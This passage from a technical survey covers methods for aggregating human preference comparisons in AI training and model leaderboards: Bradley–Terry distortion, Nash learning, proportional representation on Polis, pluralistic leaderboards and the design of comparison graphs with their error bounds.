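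A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point can make the loss much larger. Suppose β is 4.6 and 95% of raters give response Z a utility of 1, X about 0.22 and Y 0. The other 5% give Y a utility of 1 and both X and Z 0. Raters see Z a hundred times as often as X or Y, so nearly all comparisons involving X or Y are against Z. Because of the minority's votes, Y beats Z 5.9% of the time, while X beats Z 5.0% of the time. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although X's average utility is 0.21 and Y's is 0.05.

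The mistake does no harm if training can move the model to Z, the best response on average. But if the starting model almost never produces Z, the penalty prevents training from making Z much more likely, and the model shifts from X to Y instead. In examples like this one, the distortion grows exponentially with β. These examples depend on raters seeing a mix of responses very different from the mix the model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two mixes match.

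The distortion of standard training has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way, meaning that the choice of one affects the choice of the other. An arena does this when it matches strong models with each other. When raters disagree, one score per response usually cannot reproduce every win rate, so the fit gives more weight to the pairs that appear most often. Under correlated sampling, one response's most frequent opponents can differ from another's. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern for Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often, but they have not measured how far Arena's ranking is from one based on average utility.

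### Nash learning from human feedback

The goal of Nash learning from human feedback is a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model that stays equally close to the starting point. The method does not give each response a score. Developers approximate the goal by training a model against versions of itself.

With a short list of responses and no penalty, the result is a maximal lottery, which gives each response a probability of being chosen such that no other set of probabilities beats it on average. If one response beats every other by majority vote, it gets a probability of 1. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, each response gets a probability of one third. A reward model would have to rank the three or give them equal scores.

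Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning exactly matches the lower bound, so it is at most 2.3 when β is 4.6. The bound holds because the trained model wins at least half the time against the model with the highest average utility, and a model with less than 1/2.3 of that utility could not win that often. The result holds for any limit on how far the model may move and for correlated pairs, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing.

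Nash learning makes the best use of win rates, but they are its only input. Given only A and B from the table of strong and weak preferences, it would treat them as tied. Doing better requires data that records more than win rates.

### Two different comparisons from the same person

Suppose raters in one population care only about length, with half preferring short responses and half preferring long ones. Raters in another population care only about tone, with half preferring formal responses and half preferring casual ones. If raters break ties at random, any single comparison splits both populations evenly. Suppose each rater instead judges two comparisons: short and formal against long and casual, then short and casual against long and formal. Half the raters who care about length choose the short response both times, while none of the raters who care about tone do.

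Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a general version of this result. They describe each response by d numerical features and each rater by d weights, and a response's utility is the weighted sum of its features. Two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the share of raters with every combination of weights. The theorem requires that

- all raters' weights have the same overall size (their squares add up to 1);
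- the designer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.

In the basic version, raters always choose the response with the higher utility. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reached a similar result for raters who follow a Bradley–Terry model.

Under the assumptions of Ge and colleagues, one comparison per rater is enough to identify the response with the highest average utility. The designer shows each rater a random pair of responses and records the difference between their features if the rater chooses the first, and zero otherwise. The average of these records, multiplied by a known constant, equals the average weights raters give those features.

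This doesn't contradict the lower bound on distortion, because the assumptions differ. If all weights have the same overall size, a rater who barely distinguishes A from B must care about something else, and comparisons of other features will reveal it. Gölz and colleagues allow raters who care little about anything, and their designer can use only the responses on a fixed list. Real raters probably differ in how much they care, so relying on single comparisons for average utility would be risky.

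Taking two comparisons from each rater is also useful for other goals. A response with a utility of 2 for every rater has the same average utility as one with 3 for half the raters and 1 for the other half. A developer who prefers the more equal outcome needs to know how utilities vary between raters, and one comparison per rater does not show this, even in the linear model.

The number of raters required depends on how much detail the developer wants. For both the average and the variance of utilities, it grows in proportion to the number of features. Finer details of the distribution require far more raters. With ten features and two comparisons per rater, the known bound for the fourth moment (a measure that is sensitive to small groups with extreme tastes) contains a factor of 11^14, or about 380 trillion. With four comparisons per rater, that factor is 100. These are upper bounds, and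 a better method might need fewer raters, but the claim that two comparisons identify everything assumes unlimited data.

In theory, a single graded answer can replace the two comparisons. Ge and colleagues show that if raters say whether one response is better than another by more than a fixed threshold, almost any threshold is enough to identify the whole distribution. They don't estimate how many raters this would take, and "much better" would have to mean the same thing to every rater. Still, the result is a reason to keep ratings of strength instead of reducing them to wins and losses.

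### Picking the best of three

Suppose half the raters want a secular response and half want a religious one, and the three candidates are one secular response and two nearly identical religious ones. Every pairwise win rate is 50%, so a Bradley–Terry model gives the candidates equal scores and predicts that each will be the favourite of a third of raters. But when raters see all three, half choose the secular response and a quarter choose each religious one.

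*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of pattern in a model where utilities follow a joint normal distribution across the population. Two responses have a high correlation if people who like one tend to like the other. Even unlimited pairwise comparisons cannot determine the correlations. For example, if all responses have the same average utility, every win rate is 50% whatever the correlations are.

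Best-of-three choices determine the averages and correlations for three responses, up to a common scale, because they let us calculate the share of raters who hold each of the six possible orders. For example, the share who rank A first, B second and C third equals the share who prefer B to C minus the share who choose B as the best of A, B and C. Overlapping groups of three extend the result to a longer list.

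The previous section showed that groups of three cannot identify the most common favourite on a longer list. That result makes no assumptions about the population, whereas a joint normal model assumes that averages and correlations fully describe people's tastes. If tastes form a few sharply separate camps, the normal model may be wrong and its predictions for larger groups unreliable. However, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found on several real data sets that the extra information improved predictions of individual preferences.

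### Recording how long a choice takes

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover average utility from one anonymous choice per rater. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for either option builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is larger. Without response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

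In the earlier example, raters who strongly prefer A would take on average less than half as long to decide as those who slightly prefer B. The method gives quick choices more weight, averages the weighted choices over the population, and estimates the threshold from the response times. If all raters share the same threshold, the result approaches the true average utility as the number of raters grows, and the distortion falls to 1.

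Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They compared its estimate with the average of the participants' individual preferences, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The estimate scored about 0.998 with 5,000 choices. A Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so the improvement was consistent but small.

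Choosing between two payments takes little reading. When raters compare two long answers, much of the recorded time would reflect reading speed and interruptions, and careful raters would appear to have weak preferences. An extension of the model allows for time spent on things other than deciding, but nobody has yet shown that it works for comparisons of long texts. Standard preference data sets do not include response times, but these take almost no effort to record, so a designer can collect them now without relying on them.

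### More raters or more judgements each

At a fixed budget, more judgements from each person mean fewer people. The right balance depends on the cost of recruiting a rater and on how similar one rater's judgements are to each other. Let ρ be the correlation between two judgements by the same rater on similar pairs. Then k judgements from each of n raters measure a win rate as precisely as

n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

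independent labels. The table assumes that ρ is 0.2, that recruiting and training a rater costs as much as four judgements, and that the budget would pay for 8,000 judgements if recruitment were free.

| Judgements per rater | Raters | Total judgements | Standard error of a 50% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1.25 points |
| 2 | 1,333 | 2,667 | 1.06 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.00 points |
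| 20 | 333 | 6,667 | 1.34 points |

Four judgements per rater give the most precise win rate here. In general, the best number is √(F × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where recruiting a rater costs as much as F judgements. If recruitment were free, one judgement per rater would be best for measuring win rates, but lasting disagreement between raters can't be measured that way, so it is worth collecting a second judgement from at least some raters.

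A rater's judgements of different pairs give less overlapping information than their judgements of similar pairs. In Gölz and colleagues' error bound for Nash learning, an extra comparison from an existing rater reduces the main term as much as one from a new rater, until raters start to see the same pairs again. With ten equally common responses, this happens at about 100 comparisons per rater.

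Predicting individual tastes takes more judgements per person, but combining data from many people can reduce the number needed. The method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) assumes that a few hidden features describe every item, and needs substantially fewer comparisons from each user than methods that learn a single ranking.

If each rater makes four judgements, a reasonable plan is to use three on different pairs and the fourth to repeat one of those pairs. A thousand raters would then provide 1,000 repeats for estimating τ and three linked comparisons each for studying how tastes vary.

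Linking judgements requires an identifier for each rater. A random code is enough, so names are not needed. The code has to stay with every judgement through cleaning and release, because nobody can work out later which anonymous labels came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that training a model on the average reward of different types of user requires additional information about the annotators.

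## Choosing a set of outputs that represents minorities

A set of responses can please raters who want opposite things, which no single response can do. A chatbot could offer several answers to a contested question, and a public consultation could publish the ten statements that best reflect its participants' views. The top few models on a leaderboard also form a set when people try them and choose among them. In each case, every sizeable group should find something it likes in the set.

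A developer cannot tell which sets achieve this from each response's approval rate or win rate alone. Suppose half the raters approve only of the secular response from the previous section, and the other half approve only of the two nearly identical religious ones. All three responses then have an approval rate of 50%. Offering the secular response and one religious response gives every rater something they approve of, but offering the two religious responses does so for only half of them. To see this difference, the developer has to know that the same raters approve of both religious responses, so some raters must judge more than one response.

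### Justified representation

Voting theorists call the chosen set a committee. Suppose a developer chooses k outputs for n raters. The set satisfies justified representation if every group of at least n/k raters who all approve of the same output includes someone who approves of an output in the set.

Requiring one satisfied member in a large group is a stronger condition than it sounds, because it also applies to whoever is left after we remove the satisfied members. A set therefore meets the condition exactly when, for every output outside the set, fewer than n/k raters approve of that output but of nothing in the set. The two religious responses fail this test for k = 2, because half the raters approve of the secular response but of nothing in the set.

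Extended justified representation guarantees more representation to larger groups. When k outputs are chosen to represent n people, any group of at least ℓ × n/k people who all approve of the same ℓ outputs must include someone who approves of at least ℓ outputs in the chosen set. For example, if ten outputs are chosen and 30% of people all approve of the same three, at least one of those people must approve of at least three of the ten.

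### How little each participant sees on Polis

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne et al., 2022) studies this problem on Polis, an open-source platform where participants submit comments and agree or disagree with each other's. Polis lists the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. If 51% of participants agree with one group of comments and 49% with another, only the majority's comments appear on the list. Polis also groups participants with similar opinions and picks comments typical of each group, but this procedure has no formal guarantee of representation.

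In a Polis discussion about regulating ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments and voted on 10.57 of them on average, or about 5%. The data set has 1,921 voters, according to *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026). If the platform had shown comments at random, about 100 people would have voted on each comment but only about five on each pair. Most groups of three comments would have had no voter in common. These votes would be enough to estimate approval rates, but far too few to find out which comments appeal to the same people.

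### Designs fixed in advance

The simplest remedy is to decide before voting starts which comments each participant will see, and to cover enough combinations of comments. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues prove that the number of combinations needed grows very quickly with the number of comments.

Their proof places the three-response example within a long list of comments. Three randomly chosen comments stand for the secular and religious responses, nobody approves of any other comment, and the designer must choose two. Each of the three has 50% approval. Unless some participants see two of them together, the designer can only guess, and a random choice of two includes the essential one with probability 2/3. A design that covers one in 18 of all pairs has at most a 1/6 chance of covering any pair among these three, so it succeeds at most 5/6 of the time. With 39 near-duplicates instead of two,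 guessing succeeds 5% of the time. A reliable fixed design must therefore cover a number of combinations that grows in proportion to m².

Even complete information about pairs of comments is not enough to choose a set of six that represents minorities. In another example, a third of raters approve of each of seven comments, and a ninth approve of both comments in any pair. But a sixth of raters approve of only one particular comment, so the set has to include it. Identifying that comment requires data on groups of three, and the number of such groups grows with the cube of the number of comments.

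A computer search for harder examples raised the bound to m¹¹, and Halpern, Kehne and colleagues conclude from this that fixed designs are impractical. But that bound applies to sets of 72 or more outputs, and the sets must have thousands of outputs before the proof shows that a fixed design will fail more often than not. For sets of two or three, covering all pairs is enough.

Even with the smaller exponents, a long list requires many participants. If each participant votes on ten or eleven of 197 comments, collecting 100 votes on every pair takes about 38,000 people, and collecting 100 on every group of three takes over 800,000. Short lists such as CoVal's avoid this problem because each participant can judge every output.

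### Using earlier votes to choose the next question

An adaptive design uses earlier votes to decide what later participants see. The algorithm of Halpern, Kehne and colleagues improves a set one swap at a time, guided by the proportional approval voting score. Each rater gives the set 1 point for the first output they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the set's score is the average over raters. Adding an output approved by people who approve of nothing else in the set therefore raises the score more than adding one approved by the same number of people who already approve of several.

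Each rater votes on t outputs, where t must be larger than k:

1. Start with any k outputs.
2. Show new raters the whole current set plus t − k other outputs, until enough raters have judged every other output alongside the set.
3. Estimate how much adding each of these outputs would raise the score.
4. If no addition would raise it by 1/k or more, stop.
5. Otherwise add the output with the largest gain, remove the one whose loss costs least, and return to step 2.

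The stopping rule guarantees justified representation. If a share 1/k of raters approved of nothing in the set but approved of an output outside it, adding that output would raise the score by at least 1/k, because each of those raters would contribute a full point. The rule also guarantees extended justified representation.

If the algorithm starts with the two religious responses, the score is 0.75, because half the raters contribute 1.5 each. Adding the secular response would raise the score by 0.5, which is not below 1/k = 0.5, so the algorithm swaps it for a religious one. Every rater now contributes 1, and adding the other religious response back would gain only 0.25, so the algorithm stops.

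The algorithm needs fewer questions than a fixed design because it only uses the overlap between each outside output and the current set, not the overlaps among all outputs. If each question went to the whole population, the number of questions would grow in proportion to m × k² × log k.

Real raters arrive one at a time, which adds sampling error. The number of raters needed for the guarantee then grows with m × k⁶ × log k × log m, where m is the number of comments and k is the number chosen. Choosing five of 197 comments with 95% confidence, when each person votes on 20, would take over four billion raters by this formula. Protecting only groups at least twice the usual minimum size reduces this to about 13 million. No one could recruit that many people, so the bound is mainly useful for showing that the number of raters needed grows almost linearly with the number of comments.

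Part of the excess comes from throwing away all earlier votes after each swap. A second version of the algorithm reuses them, shows promising outputs more often, and makes a swap as soon as the votes clearly support it.

### Tests on Polis and Reddit

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues tested both versions on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 voters and 31 to 1,719 comments. They chose sets of five, seven and ten comments and let each voter judge 20 comments. To simulate answers to new questions, they filled in the missing votes with matrix factorization, which predicts them from patterns in the votes people cast. They also removed comments with over 60% approval, because these make representation too easy.

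The version that reuses votes met the stopping rule in 83% of cases. In the rest, it still always protected groups at least a third larger than the usual threshold. The basic version often failed with so few voters. Choosing the most approved comments failed in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

The Reddit test combined votes from r/politics and r/Conservative, two forums with opposing political leanings. Choosing the ten most approved of 2,135 comments produced a set in which about 60% of voters approved of seven or more comments, but about 25% approved of at most one. With complete votes, the swapping method reduced the share who approved of at most one to less than 10%. The adaptive version achieved similar results with 608 voters who each judged under 1% of the comments.

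These results are encouraging but likely somewhat optimistic. Matrix factorization assumes that a few hidden factors explain people's votes, so the completed votes are probably more regular than real opinions. Each simulated voter also judged about twice as many comments as the average participant in the Taiwanese discussion.

### Reaching as many people as possible

A designer might instead maximise coverage, the share of people who approve of at least one output in the set. This counts everyone equally, however unusual their tastes, whereas justified representation guarantees nothing to groups smaller than n/k. Lindeboom and colleagues study coverage under the name "diversity".

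A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the output that satisfies the most people not yet satisfied by any chosen output. With complete votes, it reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. With partial votes, getting close to that guarantee again takes about m² questions if they are fixed in advance, but only about m, ignoring logarithmic factors, if each question can depend on earlier answers.

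On 18 Polis data sets, their best algorithm with complete votes covered 6.3% more people than choosing the most approved comments, and 8.6% more than the swapping method of Halpern, Kehne and colleagues. Proportional representation and coverage are therefore different goals, and a designer has to choose between them before collecting votes.

Lindeboom and colleagues also tested adaptive versions in which each voter judged one to five groups of 20 comments. With one group per voter, these achieved at least 85% of the coverage possible with complete votes. When the researchers also made 10% of answers wrong at random, coverage fell to between 70% and 80% of that level, and five groups per voter brought it back to between 85% and 95%. Five groups require each volunteer to vote on 100 comments, about half of those in the Taiwanese discussion, which is a lot to ask. Yet the proof for one algorithm,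 which can also enforce quotas for categories of comment, would require over 700 million groups per voter.

### Asking about ranges

Asking evaluators about many outputs at once can reduce their work. Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, place all candidates on a line, such as the political spectrum, and assume that each voter approves of everything between two points. A voter can then say whether everything they approve of lies between x and y, and that one answer may reveal their opinion of hundreds of candidates. The average number of questions per voter grows only with the logarithm of k times the number of voter groups, regardless of the number of candidates.

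*Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2026) allows for several issues, with an acceptable range on each. Its algorithm guesses a set and asks every voter enough questions to check it. If the check fails, the algorithm collects complete approvals instead. The final set therefore always satisfies a strengthened form of extended justified representation, and a bad guess only adds questions. With d issues and enough voters, the algorithm asks each voter on the order of d × log(dk) questions on average.

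To use this for model responses, a designer would have to know where each response lies on every issue. That is easy for length but harder for warmth or religious tone. The assumption also fails for someone who likes very short and very long answers but nothing in between.

### Checking a set against finished data

A developer with a finished data set cannot ask evaluators further questions, but can check whether the missing votes could affect how well a set of outputs represents them. In *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021) prove that a computer can efficiently determine whether a given set satisfies justified representation under at least one way of filling in the missing votes, and whether it does under all of them.

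The second result would be a real guarantee, but sparse data cannot provide it. Suppose a developer picks a set of ten from the 197 Taiwanese comments. If the platform showed comments at random, more than half the participants saw neither a given comment outside the set nor any of the ten in it. Those participants might all approve of the outside comment and of nothing in the set. The condition would be violated if even a tenth of all participants did.

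### Leaderboards for users with different tastes

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* applies the same idea to rankings of models, where users compare pairs instead of approving or disapproving. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) require rankings to be locally stable. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all the models in the set. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models form a locally stable set for every k.

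They show with two populations of users and six models why a standard leaderboard cannot ensure this.

| Population | Rankings, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | 60% of users: abcdef; 40% of users: fedcba |
| Second | 10% of users each: abcfde, acdfeb, adefbc, adefcb, aebfdc, bcefad, bcefda, bedfac, cbdfea, cdafbe |

In both populations, 60% of users prefer the alphabetically earlier model in any given pair, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from a to f. The top three, a, b and c, include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least. These users would all prefer f, and their share exceeds the limit of one third.

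The share of users who prefer f to a, b and c is the share who rank f first among those four models, which pairwise win rates cannot determine. The platform has to learn the same user's preference between f and each of the other three. Comparing f with a set of k models this way takes about k comparisons per user.

The algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues fills the k places in rounds:

1. Find a lottery over sets of k/2 models, chosen so that if we draw a set at random, on average no more than about a share 2/k of users prefer any given outside model to the whole set.
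2. Pick one set from the lottery. A user counts as satisfied if their favourite in it is at least as good as their favourite in a quarter of the lottery's sets. Some set always leaves no more than about a quarter of users unsatisfied.
3. Keep the chosen models and repeat with the unsatisfied users and half as many places.

A satisfied user who prefers an outside model to the chosen set must also prefer it to at least a quarter of the lottery's sets. In the first round, the share of users who are satisfied but prefer that model is therefore at most four times 2/k, or 8/k. The second round has half as many places but at most a quarter of the users, so it adds at most 4/k. The third adds at most 2/k, and the total over all rounds stays below 16/k. Sampling error raises the factor slightly above 16.

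The guarantee is empty for k up to 16, because a limit of 16/k then allows all users to prefer the same outside model. To produce a ranking, the algorithm finds sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and lists them in that order, which raises the limit to 64/k. The proof therefore guarantees nothing for the top 64 places, and the case for using the method on a leaderboard rests on simulations.

Haghtalab and colleagues based their simulation on about 140,000 conversations that Arena (2025) recorded between April and July 2025. They used the top 20 models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and simulated users whose rankings varied around the Bradley–Terry ranking for one category. When users' rankings stayed close to their category's ranking, the top four and top five models in the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability. With more variation, only the top five did, and with the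 most variation, no top set did. The new rankings were stable at every length in all three settings, as were those from a simpler method that adds one model at a time and has no proven guarantee.

### What the method asks of users

The proof assumes that each user has one fixed ranking of the models and always votes according to it. Someone who prefers one model for code and another for poetry breaks this assumption, as does someone whose vote depends on which model happened to answer well that time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that prompts in the Arena data almost never recur across pairs of models, so two votes by the same person usually concern different tasks. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating the task as part of a user's type, but then a person who switches tasks between votes also changes type.

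In example runs of the simulation, about 39,000 users made a median of 24 comparisons each, and a maximum of 95, under the method with the guarantee. Under the simpler method, about 74,000 users made a median of 5 each, and a maximum of 45.

Arena's users typically give far fewer than 24 comparisons each. By May 2025, Arena had collected over three million votes from tens of millions of pairings, so most pairings produced no vote. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a market research profile, puts Arena's audience at more than five million monthly users in 2025. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the average user had given less than one vote. A paid panel could supply 24 comparisons per person much more easily than casual visitors could.

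The algorithm also chooses each user's pairs as the votes come in, so a platform cannot run it on votes it has already collected. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open the question of how to achieve fair representation with existing data.

### When early votes influence later ones

Adaptive designs let early participants influence what later ones see, which Halpern, Kehne and colleagues acknowledge as a reason to prefer a fixed design. An organised group that votes first could reject its opponents' comments and make them look unpromising. The basic algorithm limits the damage because new raters judge every comment outside the current set after each swap. The version that did better in tests shows promising comments more often, so a comment with a bad start may get fewer chances to recover. This version allows for uncertainty about comments with few votes, but its calculation assumes that every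 voter is a random draw from the population, which is false if an organised group votes first.

When comments arrive late, too few people may be left to vote on them. Polis has sometimes set a deadline for submissions, which avoids this. A designer who hires raters can also invite them in random order, and an open platform can reserve some of each participant's votes for randomly chosen comments.

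Another safeguard is to find the set adaptively and then check it with new raters under a fixed design. The check takes much less work than the search because the set no longer changes. To check a set of five chosen from 197 comments, each new rater would judge those five plus 15 others, so 13 groups of raters would cover all the comments. With 100 raters per group (1,300 in total), the estimated share who approve of a given outside comment but nothing in the set would have a standard error of about four percentage points near the 20% limit. That is precise enough to confirm a set whose shares are well below the limit, but a borderline set would need more raters.

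## Which pairs to compare and how many labels they need

A leaderboard needs a score for every candidate, so its designer has to decide which pairs raters compare and how often. This section assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which one score per candidate predicts every win rate. That assumption can fail when raters disagree. If it holds, more labels bring the scores closer to their true values in any design that links all the candidates, but some designs need far more labels than others for the same precision. With the same 900 comparisons, one design can measure the difference between two candidates three times as precisely as another.

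The design forms a comparison graph, with a node for each candidate and a link for each pair that raters compared. The shape of this graph and the number of comparisons on each link determine most of the error.

### When finite scores exist

Suppose a new model wins all ten of its comparisons against opponents that each have a score of 0. If the new model's score is 5, the probability of ten wins is 93.5%. If its score is 10, the probability is 99.95%. A higher score always makes ten wins more likely, so no finite score fits best, just as a single rater's choice could not determine the size of the gap between two responses.

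L. R. Ford Jr. showed in 1957 that finite scores exist if and only if, however we divide the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. This condition fails if one model is undefeated, because the others have no win against it, or if one model has lost every comparison. It also fails if five strong models won every comparison with five weak ones. The data then put no upper limit on the gap between the two groups, even if results within each group were mixed.

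Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to find the affected pairs. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, then look for routes between two candidates A and B that follow the arrows:

- If routes lead both from A to B and from B to A, the fitted probability that A wins lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If routes lead only from A to B, the fitted probability is 1.
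- If there is no route in either direction, the data do not determine the probability.

Fitting software often gives no clear warning that some scores are infinite. Butler and Whelan note that this is the usual reason an iterative method reaches its iteration limit. Any score the method prints then depends on when it stopped.

Ford's condition often fails when candidates have few comparisons. Among 50 equally good candidates with five comparisons each, about three will win or lose all five by luck.

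The usual remedy is to pull extreme scores towards the average. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this, a ridge penalty and a Bayesian prior. A ridge penalty subtracts ρ/2 times the square of each score from the log-likelihood. With this penalty, the fitted score for the model with ten wins is 1.6 if ρ is 1 and 3.4 if ρ is 0.1. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) mentions another method, which David Firth developed to reduce bias. If the opponents' scores are known, this method amounts to adding half a win and half a loss to the record, which gives a score of log(10.5/0.5), or 3.0.

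These three scores come from the same ten wins, so the size of the model's lead depends on the designer's choice of method. Comparing the model with stronger opponents until it loses a few times is a better solution if the budget allows.

A designer can also estimate the risk in advance. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) proves that if the graph is sufficiently well connected, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√m for m candidates. This bound is about 6% for 1,000 candidates, but 63% for ten, which is too high to be useful.

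### A comparison graph as an electrical circuit

Suppose raters compare A with B ten times and B with C ten times, but never A with C. The graph Laplacian is a matrix that records these counts. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons that involve one candidate, and each off-diagonal entry is the negative of the number of comparisons between two candidates.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
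| **A** | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| **B** | −10 | 20 | −10 |
| **C** | 0 | −10 | 10 |

The Laplacian measures how much a change in the scores would alter the score differences between the pairs that raters compared. It squares the change in the difference for each comparison and adds up the results. The total is 10 if only A's score rises by 1, and 0 if all three scores rise by 1, because then no difference changes.

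The spectral gap is the smallest total that changes to the scores can produce when they average zero and their squares add up to 1. In this example it is 10, produced by raising A and lowering C by the same amount. A small spectral gap means the scores could change in some way that hardly affects the comparisons, so the data measure that change poorly. The spectral gap is zero if the graph is in separate parts.

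Unlike the spectral gap, which describes the whole graph, effective resistance describes a single pair of candidates. Each comparison acts like a 1-ohm resistor connecting two candidates. Ten comparisons of A and B are ten resistors in parallel, with a combined resistance of 1/10 ohm. Resistances along a route add up, so if B and C also have ten comparisons and A connects to C only through B, the effective resistance between A and C is 1/10 + 1/10, or 0.2 ohms.

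When the candidates are about equally good, the variance of an estimated score difference is about four times the effective resistance. The standard error is therefore √(4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63 for A and B, and √(4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.89 for A and C. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) relates effective resistance to the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on the precision of any unbiased method.

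The factor of four comes from the information in a single comparison, which is p(1 − p) when one candidate wins with probability p. This is 0.25 for an even match but 0.09 if one candidate wins 90% of the time, so the uneven pair needs 2.8 times as many comparisons as the even one for the same precision.

### Ten models and 900 comparisons

A designer has ten models of similar quality and can collect 900 independent comparisons. The table shows six designs, each of which divides the comparisons equally among a different set of pairs. The last three columns describe the pair of models whose difference each design measures worst. One unit of score equals about 174 points on the Elo scale, which chess and many leaderboards use.

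| Design | Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Spectral gap | Highest effective resistance | Standard error | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 100 | 10 | 0.090 | 0.60 | 104 |
| Two groups of five, joined by one pair | 21 | about 43 | 13 | 0.042 | 0.41 | 71 |
| Ring | 10 | 90 | 34 | 0.028 | 0.33 | 58 |
| Star | 9 | 100 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.28 | 49 |
| Three opponents each | 15 | 60 | 120 | 0.013 | 0.23 | 40 |
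| Complete | 45 | 20 | 200 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 35 |

In the chain, raters compare the first model with the second, the second with the third and so on. The two ends are nine links apart and each link has a resistance of 1/100, so the effective resistance is 0.09 and the standard error is √0.36 = 0.60. Two equally good models at the ends could easily appear to differ by 104 Elo points, as if one beat the other 65% of the time. The standard error for the difference between neighbouring models is only 0.20, so the chain is imprecise only for models that are far apart in it.

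Comparing the models at the two ends of the chain turns it into a ring. This reduces the largest standard error from 104 to 58 points with the same total number of comparisons, because there are now two routes between any two models.

In the star design, raters compare each of nine outer models with one central model. Any two outer models are two links apart, so the effective resistance between them is 0.02. The standard error of the difference between the central model and an outer model is 0.20.

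In the complete design, two models have 20 direct comparisons and are also linked through each of the other eight models. Each indirect route has 20 comparisons on each of its two links, so it counts as ten direct comparisons. The total is 20 + 8 × 10 = 100, so the effective resistance is 1/100 = 0.01. No other design with 900 comparisons has a lower average effective resistance.

The design that gives each model three opponents comes close, although it uses only a third of the pairs. Each model is assigned a different pair of digits from 1 to 5, and raters compare two models only if they have no digit in common. Any two models that raters don't compare directly share exactly one opponent.

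For a complete design with m candidates of similar quality and N comparisons, the standard error of any score difference is

2 × √((m − 1) / N).

For a standard error of 10 Elo points, ten models need about 10,900 comparisons and 100 models need about 120,000. These figures assume independent labels. If each rater makes four comparisons of similar pairs, and those comparisons have a correlation of 0.2 as in the earlier example, the designer needs 1.6 times as many comparisons.

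### Error bounds for larger graphs

A designer with hundreds of candidates needs to know how the error grows with the size of the graph. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the squared error of the scores, averaged over the candidates, is at most a constant divided by the spectral gap. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than m/N.

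Complete designs, stars and expanders achieve this rate. Expanders are graphs where each candidate has only a few opponents but every large group is well connected to the rest. For chains, rings and pairs of groups joined by a single link, the error grows at a rate between m²/N and m³/N. To keep the error the same when the number of candidates doubles, the first three designs need about twice as many comparisons, while a chain needs between four and eight times as many.

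Shah and colleagues also tested five designs on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of three tasks, they randomly assigned 140 workers to the designs. The tasks were to judge the areas of circles, people's ages in photographs and distances between cities. The complete design gave the most accurate scores and the chain gave the least accurate. These tasks have correct answers, so the experiment supports the theory only for cases where raters are trying to estimate the same thing.

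An average can hide a large error in one candidate's score, which matters if that candidate appears to be the best. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, bound the largest error of any score. If raters compare each linked pair L times, the error is at most a constant times

(1/λ₁) × [(d_max/d_min) × √(m/L) + √(d_max × log m / L)],

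where λ₁ is the spectral gap if each linked pair counts once, and d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of opponents that a candidate has. Their proof adds a small ridge penalty to the fit.

For two complete groups joined by one link, this bound requires the number of comparisons to grow as m⁵ × log m. Li and colleagues reduce this to m² by fitting each group separately, assigning about m comparisons to the link, and using the result to put both groups on one scale. Part of this improvement comes from avoiding a pessimistic bound. Chen points out that spectral-gap bounds do not capture the true error rate, and in this graph the effective resistance between the groups is only slightly higher than that of the link itself.

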